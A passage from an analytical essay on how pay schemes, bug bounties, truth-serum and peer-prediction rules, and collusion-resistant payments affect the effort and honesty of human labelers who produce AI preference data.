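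The experiments are therefore least informative about preference labels. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance* warns social scientists that the studies in which pay improved work all relied on objective checks. The Prolific experiment on golden questions did use preference pairs, but it had no comparison group without a bonus.

Pay can also make people work faster but less well, as *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* found when it compared volunteers with workers under several pay schemes on the same difficult task.

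People also respond to what the work is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, gave a second no explanation, and told a third that its labels would be discarded. By Vaughan's account, the first group did more work than the second, but its labels weren't significantly more accurate. The third group did about as much work as the second, but did it worse. Telling labelers what a project is for costs much less than a raise, but a lab that does so should expect more labels, not more accurate ones.

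### Small payments and crowding out

Crowding out is the idea that a payment can displace a person's own reasons for doing something. If so, a small bonus could be worse than none. The best-known evidence is *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000).

In "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All", Gneezy and Rustichini paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test of reasoning and computation. They split the students into four groups of 40, which earned an extra 0, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each right answer. The 0.1-shekel group did worse than the group that earned nothing extra and worse than the two higher-paid groups. A perfect score at 0.1 shekels would have added only 5 shekels to the 60, or about 8%, which is close to the 10% bonus in the study by Shaw and colleagues.

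In the 1998 working paper, Gneezy and Rustichini asked another 53 students to act as employers. Each would earn a shekel for every right answer a test-taker gave, and could pass on either 0.1 shekels of it or nothing. The vast majority seemed to expect the small payment to improve performance.

A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News compares the effect of pay with the differences between students. The largest gap between the medians at any two pay rates was 13 correct answers, from 24 at 0.1 shekels to 37 at 1 shekel. Within the 1-shekel group, the gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was also 13. Choosing better test-takers could therefore have raised scores as much as choosing the best pay rate.

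*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) tested small payments on a much larger scale. It gave 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers ten minutes to alternately press the "a" and "b" keys as often as they could, scoring one point for each alternation. Everyone got $1, and the researchers varied what they offered on top across 18 groups of more than 500 people each. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised effort by 33% over no bonus. Raising the bonus to 10 cents per 100 points increased effort by only another 7%.

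Workers offered a bonus of a tenth of a cent per 100 points, or about 2 cents for the whole session, did 24% better than workers with no bonus. Crowding out would have made them do worse, and the 208 academic experts whom DellaVigna and Pope surveyed expected them to do 12% worse on average. Messages that compared workers with others or stressed the importance of the task raised effort by 15–21% at no extra cost.

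A simple version of the researchers' model predicts the result for the tiny bonus. Suppose effort is proportional to

(s + p)ᵃ,

where p is the bonus in cents per 100 points, s is the value to the worker of everything else that makes them try, and a says how strongly effort responds to the total. The results for 0, 1 and 10 cents fit if a is about 0.029 and s is about 0.00006 cents. The formula then predicts a 24% rise for a tenth of a cent, exactly what happened. The fitted s is far too small to take literally as the value of liking the work or wanting to please an employer, but a has a useful meaning. Once people have a noticeable bonus, doubling it raises effort by about 2%.

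Going from 1 cent to 10 cents raised a typical worker's total pay from about $1.20 to $3.14, an increase of 162%, while effort rose by 7%. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in pay, was therefore about 0.04. It may be higher for other work, because pressing keys is tiring and has a physical limit.

The setting probably explains why the two experiments found different effects from small payments. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people treat a task differently once a price is attached to it. The students in Haifa who weren't paid per answer could treat the test as a challenge, whereas people on Mechanical Turk had come to earn money and already saw the task as work. DellaVigna and Pope also say that the published studies may be too few or too selective, and that experts may have relied on them too much.

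Labelers are more like the Mechanical Turk workers, so a lab needn't worry much that a small bonus will put them off, but it may not make them work harder either. A payment for every 100 points rewards each bit of extra effort, while a 5-cent bonus for passing a test may not seem worth another read through the article. A small payment is more likely to put off people who break models for fun and tell the lab about it for free, because a very small bounty could make their hobby feel like a badly paid job.

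### What Google got for higher bounties

The best evidence on red teamers' pay comes from bounties for ordinary software flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's main bounty programme using the company's own data. Google raised the programme's rewards in July 2024, after barely changing them since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed the same.

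The study covers 957 verified vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Wang and colleagues counted each vulnerability once, however many people reported it, and left out those from grants and special events. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose reward tables didn't change. "Tier 0" below means vulnerabilities in the products where an attack could have a global impact, and "high merit" means reports that reviewers marked as exceptional.

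| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | about +171% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | +128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | about +210% | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
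| Comparison programmes, all | 14.9 | 16.5 | +76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

At an elasticity of 0.21, a programme that doubles its average reward gets reports of about 21% more flaws. That is a poor return if the programme values all flaws equally, but the extra reports included many more Tier 0 flaws, the ones Google wanted most. Spending on Tier 0 flaws rose from about $2,500 to $55,400 a month, an increase of roughly $17,600 for each extra flaw. That is a small price if an attacker could otherwise have used the flaw to take over people's accounts.

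One of the two groups behind these Google results was veterans, who had taken part before the rise. They didn't find more flaws overall, and their share of the total was no higher than usual. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws, so they seem to have moved their effort from easier targets to more valuable ones.

The number of newcomers hardly rose either. Most first-time reporters never find a real flaw, and higher rewards didn't change that. But a small group of those who joined after July 2024 found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether these people were more skilled, worked longer hours or came over from another company's programme.

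They suggest that many reporters come across flaws in their normal work or as a hobby, and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. Others hunt for flaws as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. A large pay increase for difficult flaws would attract these professionals without bringing in many more casual reports, which is the pattern in the table.

### How much of this to believe

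Judging by the monthly averages, the Tier 0 result is based on about 26 flaws, with six found in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. If hunters had happened to find 12 in the earlier period instead of six, the elasticity would have been about 3.2 instead of 7.24.

The elasticity also depends on the formula. Wang and colleagues measure each change as a percentage of its starting value, which produces very large numbers when the starting value is close to zero. Another common method divides by the average of the starting and final values, which lowers the Tier 0 elasticity to about 2.1 and raises the figure for all flaws to about 0.3. Tier 0 reports are still more responsive to pay than reports overall, but about seven times as responsive instead of 35.

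Google controls the reward table but not the average reward, which also depends on what people find. In the comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% although the tables didn't change. In the main programme, the shift towards Tier 0 flaws also pushed up the average, which makes the response for all flaws look weaker. Google also reorganised the table from four product groups into five at the same time, so differences in how reviewers sorted flaws could account for some of the rise in Tier 0.

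It isn't clear that the reward caused the increase in flaws overall. The researchers fitted one trend to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after. They estimated a jump of 13 flaws a month and a steeper trend. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a jump at least that large about 9% of the time, and the same is true of the change in trend. These tests are weak because they have only six months of later data, and a flaw can take months to find. The evidence for a jump in Tier 0 reports is much stronger, because chance would produce one at least as large as the jump observed only 0.5% of the time.

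Google also launched and publicised a separate bounty programme for its cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. This check may understate the effect of the reward, because a large grant drew some of the best hunters away from the rest of the programme in December.

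*Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) also found a low overall response. It estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 from HackerOne data, which mostly concern smaller companies and less severe flaws. If people looking for flaws in OpenAI's products respond like Google's hunters, quadrupling the rewards would bring in perhaps 50% to 65% more verified flaws.

Some of those flaws would be found by hunters drawn away from other companies' programmes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that hunters have good reason to move to new programmes, because the difficulty of finding more flaws in an old one grows faster than the rewards. Wang and colleagues know of no other large programme that raised its rewards during their study, so Google's became more attractive relative to the others. If every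 AI lab raised its bounties at once, each would draw fewer hunters from the others, and the response would probably be smaller.

The study also counts verified flaws instead of reports, so it leaves out the work of reading reports that didn't lead to a verified flaw. It ends before AI tools changed the work, and a higher bounty in 2026 may bring in more computing time as well as more human effort, along with many more weak reports like those that overwhelmed curl.

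### Bug hunters and labelers

Google's hunters could choose what to work on, so a hunter who saw the new table could drop an easy target and spend a month on a Tier 0 product. A labeler usually gets the next pair in a queue and can't choose the pairs the lab cares about more. Paying extra for important pairs may make labelers more careful with them, if effort helps on those pairs, but it won't lead labelers to seek them out.

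Labelers choose how many hours to work and for which company, so higher pay could attract a few unusually good ones, as it attracted a few unusually productive hunters. Finding a Tier 0 flaw shows that a hunter has some skill, but a lab can't tell whether a good preference label came from skill or luck. A lab that raises its hourly rate therefore also needs good screening to recognise the better labelers.

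Labelers with several duties can also shift their attention, but in the two-task model they shift it towards whatever the lab measures. Google benefited when bug hunters changed targets because its reviewers could recognise a valuable flaw.

A lab could give labelers more of the hunters' freedom by letting them choose from several queues, with higher rates for difficult work such as checking medical advice or long proofs. Labelers with the right knowledge would have a reason to choose the work they do best. But the higher rates would also attract people who thought they could pass for experts, so the lab would have to check the difficult queue most closely, and checking costs the most there.

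## Does the pay make people report what they believe?

Labelers can mislead a lab by guessing without reading, submitting a chatbot's choice as their own, or misreporting their opinion to push the model towards what they want. Payment schemes work best against guessing, because most pay less for answers unrelated to the task. They work less well against copying when the chatbot is good, and worst against people who will accept lower pay to steer the model.

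### How each form of pay tempts people

An hourly wage gives labelers no direct reason to lie about which answer they prefer, but it tempts them to let a chatbot choose while they do something else. If the company times them and drops slow workers, using a chatbot also makes them look fast.

A fixed price per task rewards copying a chatbot's answer much more than honest work. Suppose a lab pays $1 for each pair of answers a labeler compares. Comparing them carefully takes three minutes and pasting them into a chatbot takes 20 seconds, so an honest labeler earns $20 an hour and a copier earns $180. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in online surveys, where a fixed payment per survey encourages people to rush through as many as they can.

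Labelers who are paid simply for agreeing with each other are tempted to hide a minority view, even when they have read both answers. The better peer prediction rules remove this temptation in theory, and several experiments have tested whether people then tell the truth.

### Tests of the Bayesian truth serum

Researchers usually can't test honesty directly because they can't see what people believe. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) got around this by asking people which names, films, brands and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. Weaver and Prelec then paid some people by the Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's rule that rewards answers more common than people predicted.

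In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognised each of 72 items. Under the truth serum, the top-scoring third got $25 each, while in the control group a random third did. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, which directly rewarded lying. In the second experiment, 117 students saw 60 items online. Under the truth serum, they were paid for each answer and saw the amount straight away. The reward for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents.

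| Pay | Fake items "recognised", first experiment | Fake items, second experiment | Real items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Reward for recognising items | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum and reward for recognising items | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

The truth serum greatly reduced false claims without making people deny much of what they really knew. Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. For example, 43% of the people paid only by the truth serum in the second experiment said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, an invented sequel to two real films. In the first experiment, people under the truth serum took 55 seconds longer on average, so they may have made fewer false claims partly because they took more care.

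The instructions said that an MIT professor had invented the scoring and that it rewarded truthful answers, so people may have responded to that claim rather than to the money. To test this, Weaver and Prelec gave another 27 people the payments without the explanation. These people claimed to know fewer fake items as they went along, and by the last quarter they did better than the earlier control group. This suggests that people can learn from payments alone that honest answers earn more, although the group was small and its scores came from the earlier experiment.

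The truth serum also did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. When 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, those who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the fake items, compared with 21% under the truth serum. The experiment had no control group with neither, so it can't show whether the oath helped.

The final experiment was closer to preference labeling because it asked for an opinion. People voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Among people who voted hypothetically but were paid by the truth serum, it fell to 47%. With 114 people in four groups, the percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

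The scheme also seems to help with embarrassing questions. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research. Incentives for honesty led more of them to admit to questionable practices, especially ones they considered hard to defend.

Frank and colleagues found a smaller effect in a much larger test on Mechanical Turk. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and paid a cent for every reported head. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, and people who stood to win 50 cents for a high truth serum score reported 47%.

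In a second test, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers. Both truth serum groups reported more honestly than the control group. The group that could see the current score for each possible answer was not significantly more honest than the group that couldn't. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from telling people that an algorithm was measuring their honesty.

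The theory supports the same conclusion. The truth serum relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about other people's answers, but one person's coin flip gives no evidence of how anyone else's coin landed. A person who understood the rule perfectly would therefore have had no reason to report tails honestly.

The truth serum also makes honesty the best choice only if enough other people are honest. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people who were rewarded only for recognising items lied so often that their lies were more common than they predicted. If the researchers had scored this group with the truth serum, claiming to know a fake item would have earned 0.23 points on average, and admitting ignorance would have earned 0.08.

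### A game in which players learned to ignore the question

The most discouraging result for peer prediction comes from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014). The study recruited about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the players visited a house that gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, and gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind they had, truthfully or not. The clown paid each player based on how their claim compared with the other players' claims.

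In the first version, three players played 20 rounds of the game. A player earned $1.50 if they and a randomly chosen partner both said "M&M's", and $1.20 if both said "gummy bears". If they disagreed, the player got 10 or 30 cents. If everyone else was honest, a player with a gummy bear could expect about 90 cents for reporting it and 57 cents for claiming an M&M. Honesty was therefore an equilibrium, and it paid 91 cents on average. But if everyone said "M&M's" every time, everyone got $1.50.

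Many players worked this out without talking to each other. The share of games in which everyone followed the "M&M's" strategy rose from 8% to about 46%, while players settled on honesty in only about 5% of games. Gao and colleagues then changed the payments so that agreeing on either sweet paid the same, but 36% of games ended with everyone saying "gummy bears", the slightly more common sweet.

Two further versions used four players and discouraged them from all giving the same answer. In one, unanimous answers paid 15 cents, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Players mostly stopped giving unanimous answers, but they didn't settle on honesty in any game of either version. In the other version, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they didn't understand the payment table.

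Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat 90 cents a round. About two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, even though they would have been paid the same for lying.

This is good evidence that a payment rule can make honest people start looking for a better strategy. However, the game differs from labeling in ways that favored flat pay. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, but comparing two long answers may take several minutes, so a labeler on flat pay has a reason to skip the comparison. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction suits tasks where honesty takes much more effort than gaming the rule. They also told players that false claims were acceptable, and showed those in the peer prediction games a summary of the others' earlier claims. A lab can forbid false answers and keep labelers from seeing one another's work.

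Later schemes remove the main attraction of the "M&M's" strategy. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, divide the reward for a match by how common the answer is across other tasks. If labelers agree on an answer that makes up a share R of the reports, each scores

1/R − 1,

and a labeler who doesn't match scores −1. As under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, people who all give the same answer or guess score zero on average.

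A point must be worth more when fewer of the other labelers are honest, so a labeler who distrusts colleagues needs a stronger incentive to do honest work. In the earlier safety example, $1.54 a point was enough to repay 10 cents' worth of effort if everyone else was honest. If half the others are guessing, a condition in the paper requires $3.09.

People also learn about payments over time, as Gao's players did. Feng and colleagues had an encouraging result for correlated agreement, but they also prove that no such scheme can guarantee that everyone who learns sensibly ends up reporting honestly. Two labelers may each earn as much on average as any fixed strategy would have earned them and still end up ignoring the task.

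### Why people give up money by lying

Even when a payment rule provably pays people the most for honest reports, they may misreport because they don't understand the rule, don't believe what the lab tells them about it, or lose too little by lying to care. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a rule with unusually strong theoretical support in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

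Their rule uses the quadratic formula from the section on hidden checks, but pays in chances of winning $8 rather than in dollars. Honesty is then best for anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning, even someone who dislikes risk. In the experiment, students learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and only had to report that number. They all read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

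| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The full numerical incentives | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Knowing the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who honestly reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead gives chances of 91% and 51%. This can look safer, but it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. Some students stayed at 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was.

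The calculator helped, so students had misreported partly because the rule was hard to understand. But many still misreported with the calculator, perhaps because they thought 8 cents was a fair price for some protection in case the less likely colour came up. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than you enjoy an equal gain, can also pull reports towards the middle. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam in which a quadratic rule adjusted for loss aversion recovered people's beliefs fairly accurately.

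Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and found, as in the original, that men were more overconfident than women, but the difference disappeared among participants who saw the numerical incentives. A lab that paid labelers to state their confidence might likewise underestimate how sure they were.

One reply is that the lab should give simple instructions, such as telling labelers that careful, honest answers earn the most on average, and give the formula to anyone who asks. In the group of 60 students who didn't see the incentives, only one asked for the details. Weaver and Prelec also warn that a full explanation may confuse people or encourage them to game the scoring.

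I think this is good advice for short projects, but people who work for months will learn how the payments work. Danz and colleagues gave another group simple instructions, then showed them their chances of winning after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, though, seeing the payments made people more honest.

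The size of the penalty could explain the difference. In the first truth serum experiment, claiming to know a fake item scored an average of 1.33 points less than admitting ignorance. The students who reported probabilities lost almost nothing by misstating them slightly. People learn from experience how much dishonesty lowers their score, so a lab that relies on simple instructions should first make sure that the penalty is large enough to notice.

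Labelers also need a reason to believe the instructions. The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found that many data workers work under standards that aren't completely clear. People who have seen colleagues lose work without explanation may not trust a company's promise not to penalize unusual but honest answers.

Honesty may not be quite the best strategy, even for a labeler who trusts and understands the payment rule. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, object that most proofs assume people simply see an answer as "safe" or "unsafe". Real labelers form an impression of how risky an answer is and flag it if the risk exceeds some cut-off.

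Suppose labelers flag 26% of all answers, and half of them flag an answer right at the cut-off in the lab's policy. Under correlated agreement, flagging an answer pays whenever a colleague is more likely to flag it than to flag an average answer. A labeler who expects 35% of colleagues to flag an answer therefore expects to earn more by flagging it, even if it falls below the cut-off. If everyone does this, the team will flag more and more answers that the policy allows. A few golden questions close to the cut-off would help prevent this.

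### Copying an AI's answer

Undisclosed AI use became a known problem in crowd work soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise research abstracts used a language model. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a lot and data companies have started enforcing bans on workers using them.

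In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (September 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their tasks. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that companies had caught many of them. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, but there is no reliable count of how many use AI this way. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

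To spot AI-written work, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions rule out AI detection software as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They also mustn't tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. This secrecy makes sense for catching people who copy from AI, but it leaves an honest contractor who writes quickly with little chance to answer a false accusation.

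A dismissed contractor told Cox that they took no joy in the work and "just needed a little boost". A higher wage might make such a person more afraid of losing the job, but the task would be just as boring.

When labelers only click on one of two answers, their writing style can't show whether they copied from an AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction to look for copying in labels of this kind. The lab collects some labels from an AI, then checks whether two people's answers are related in ways that the AI's answers don't explain.

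If 10% of the items that the AI calls safe are really unsafe, two honest labelers who are each right 80% of the time will tend to flag some of the same items. On these items alone, the simple agreement score from the section on peer prediction gives them about 0.065 on average. Two labelers who copy the AI mark all of these items safe and score zero. Zhang and colleagues tested their own version on real crowdsourcing data and found that it robustly detected low-effort cheating.

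The check gets much harder as the AI improves. If only 1% of the items the AI calls safe are unsafe, the honest labelers' average score falls to about 0.007. The lab would then need roughly 80 times as many labels to tell honest labelers from copiers with the same confidence. An honest labeler whose opinions match the AI's will also look like a copier, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely, but isn't enough by itself to dismiss them.

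### Labelers who want to change the model

Some labelers care what the lab does with their answers. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox they felt guilty about the job and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others rated the same prompts. A few golden questions would probably catch someone who always picks the worst answer, but would probably miss someone who is dishonest only on political questions.

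*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers of this second kind, who misreport to get a model they like better. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting.

In one of their examples, one labeler cares only about one quality of an answer, such as detail, and another cares only about a second, such as warmth. The lab can train the model to give answers with half a unit of each, or with three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, the lab chooses the balanced answers because they give more total satisfaction. But if the labeler who likes detail pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the detailed answers appear better overall, and the lab chooses those instead. That labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to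 zero.

In the worst case, a single liar can do far more damage than this by exaggerating a preference about some quality that nobody really cares about. This worst case applies to methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then add them up, so an extreme preference counts for more. If the lab pools everyone's clicks instead, a liar can influence the result only through their own share of the clicks. The worst case therefore doesn't contradict the earlier calculation that one careless labeler in a hundred has no detectable effect.

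A strategyproof method, meaning one where labelers can't gain by lying, can leave them much less satisfied with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For a team of 40, like the one that worked on InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. In the first case the other 39 may hate the result, and in the second everyone may prefer a third option.

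The proposed compromise is to use the median. The lab estimates how much each labeler values each quality, takes the middle value for each quality, and trains the model to do well on a cautious estimate of those values. Suppose three labelers give detail weights of +2, +1 and −2, where a negative weight means that the person likes brevity. A lab that used the average, about +0.3, would make the model more detailed. The third labeler could change that by always choosing the briefer answer, even when they liked the longer one for other reasons. If this made their estimated weight −9, the average would drop to −2 and the model would become brief.

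The median is +1 in both cases, so exaggerating has no effect. The third labeler could move the median only by pretending to like detail, which would push the model away from what that labeler wants.

But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the weights are +1, +1 and −5, the median is still +1, which means a detailed model, although a brief one would give the three labelers more satisfaction in total. This matters if, say, only the third labeler uses a screen reader and has to listen to every word.

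The method is also only approximately strategyproof, because the lab has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The bound on what a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The guarantee also assumes that the lab can adjust each quality of an answer independently. But more detailed answers are usually longer, and a labeler might exploit that link.

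Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise a different approach by Hao and Duan, in which labelers give feedback over several rounds and the lab combines it in a weighted average. Over time the lab works out which labeler is the most accurate and adjusts the weights so that anyone who wants to influence the model later has a reason to be honest now, without any change in pay. If a labeler's weight falls from a third to a tenth, for example, an exaggeration that used to move the average by 3 points moves it by only 0.9.

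Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this approach assumes labelers care about the lab's estimate of people's preferences, when they are more likely to care about what the finished model does. The approach also requires some standard of accuracy. That is reasonable for factual errors, but on questions of taste the lab could reduce the influence of people whose honest opinions are unusual.

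## Do the schemes survive collusion?

Collusion here means any coordination that raises people's pay without giving the lab the work it wants. Labelers might agree to always pick the first answer, or keep a shared list of golden questions. One person might open five accounts and submit the same answers from each. Labelers who have never met can also give matching answers because they all ask the same chatbot. This last kind is the hardest to prevent, because the labelers don't need to trust each other and there is no agreement for the lab to discover.

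### When everyone copies the same AI

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score subtracts two labelers' agreement across different tasks from their agreement on shared ones. If each labeler is right 80% of the time on balanced tasks, honest work earns each of them 0.18 per task. If both submit the same AI model's answers instead, they agree on every shared task and their answers to different tasks match about half the time, so each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Copying therefore pays nearly three times as much as honest work and takes almost no effort.

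Kong's score has the same problem. With four balanced tasks, labelers who copy the AI's answer average 0.25 and honest labelers about 0.032. Kong proved that honesty is the best choice whatever others do, but the proof only covers people who distort their own opinion, and copiers use the AI's answer as a second source of information.

Copying can pay even when everyone else is honest. If the AI is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the other labeler's, the first person to copy it earns

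0.3 × (2a − 1).

That is 0.12 for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 0.18 at 80% and 0.24 at 90%. Once the AI is as accurate as a careful labeler, the first copier loses nothing, and each later copier gains more because there are other copiers to agree with.

When labelers copy an AI, the lab gets worse labels even if the AI is as accurate as each labeler. A majority vote of three independent labelers who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. If all three copy the same AI, which is also right 80% of the time, their vote is right only 80% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes it look more reliable.

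Labelers can also coordinate on something meaningless, such as choosing "A" whenever the prompt has an even number of words. This earns 0.50 when two members of the group are paired, but zero when a member is paired with an honest outsider. If the lab pairs people at random, the rule pays better than honest work only once the group includes about 26% of the workforce. If a point is worth $1 and careful work takes 10 cents' worth of effort, about 12% is enough. Random pairing therefore protects a large project fairly well against a small group with a private rule, but not against a chatbot that everyone can use.

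### Checking some answers against a trusted one

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that for every peer prediction scheme that works without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting something easy to observe than by doing the work. The main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see the length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. The scheme uses only the reported grades, so it can't distinguish a grade based on the argument from one based on the formatting.

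Their alternative is to stop comparing people with each other. The lab gets a trusted answer for a random share p of the tasks and pays according to how well the labeler's answers match it. The other tasks pay a flat fee. Suppose a point on a checked task is worth v dollars, and careful work takes effort worth c. Working then beats copying if

p·v·(honest score − copying score) ≥ c.

Suppose the trusted answers are always right and the score subtracts chance agreement as before. A labeler who is right 80% of the time scores 0.30 on a checked task, while one who copies an AI that is right 70% of the time scores 0.20. If v is $5 and c is 10 cents, the lab has to check 20% of the tasks.

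| How often the AI is right | Tasks to check, flat fee on the rest | Tasks to check, peer prediction on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 7% | at least 55% |
| 60% | 10% | at least 65% |
| 70% | 20% | at least 81% |
| 75% | 40% | at least 92% |
| 80% (as good as the labeler) | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that agreement with a colleague on an unchecked task also pays $5 a point. The lab then needs more checks because it has to offer more than the 0.50 that copiers earn from one another. Reducing the reward for agreement lowers the figures, but not below those for the flat fee. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that this holds for many existing schemes, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues, as long as the cue varies enough between tasks.

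The theorem covers the number of checks but not the amount paid in rewards, so it suits schools, which can give marks for free, better than labs, which have to pay for each point. The researchers had also used checks with flat rewards in a large class for three years and found that the system worked well, although students have other reasons to take grading seriously.

Even without collusion, researchers have compared peer prediction with spot checks by at least three measures, which sometimes gave contradictory answers, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They propose rating each peer prediction scheme by the amount of spot checking it is equivalent to.

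Spot checks are least useful on close preference pairs, where careful work hardly raises the chance of matching an expert. If people split 60 to 40, the lab would have to check every label even at $5 a point. And if the AI matches the trusted answers as often as careful people do, no amount of random checking makes careful work pay better than copying the AI. The lab then needs items on which it knows the AI is wrong, like the planted errors described earlier.

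### Payments that can withstand a group

Sometimes a lab has no trusted answers to check reports against. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) works out how much collusion a payment rule can withstand without them. In its example, customers review a plumber, and a website pays them when their report matches another customer's. Each customer earns $2.62 if both reports are bad and $1.54 if both are good. Honest customers average about $1.40, but those who agree to always complain get $2.62.

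Comparing each report with three others fixes this. A bad report pays $12.37 if exactly one of the other three is good, and a good report pays $6.29 if exactly two are. Almost every other combination pays nothing, so a group that always gives the same report earns nothing. Honest customers earn about $1.82 on average.

A group can still beat this rule by giving its members different roles. If three of the four always say "good" and one always says "bad", the three get $6.29 each and the fourth gets almost nothing. The fourth will refuse unless the others share the money. If they share it, the group earns nearly $19 for four reports, compared with about $7.30 for four honest reports. Jurca and Faltings proved that when everyone can join the group and take different roles, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium.

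The problem is even worse if people compare notes after seeing the plumber's work. Once someone knows what the other three will say, each of the two answers they could give pays a fixed amount, whatever their own experience was. So no payment rule can make the honest answer pay strictly more for both possible experiences.

The lab can resist collusion much better if some people stay honest, even if it can't tell who they are. Payments can then make honesty the best choice for each member of a colluding group of up to half the reporters, whatever the other members do. A larger group can offset any set of honest reports with its own. In the plumber example, protection against two colluders out of four raises the average payment only from about $1.15 to $1.25. But across 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost began to rise exponentially once colluders made up more than a third of the reporters,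 which Jurca and Faltings consider the practical limit.

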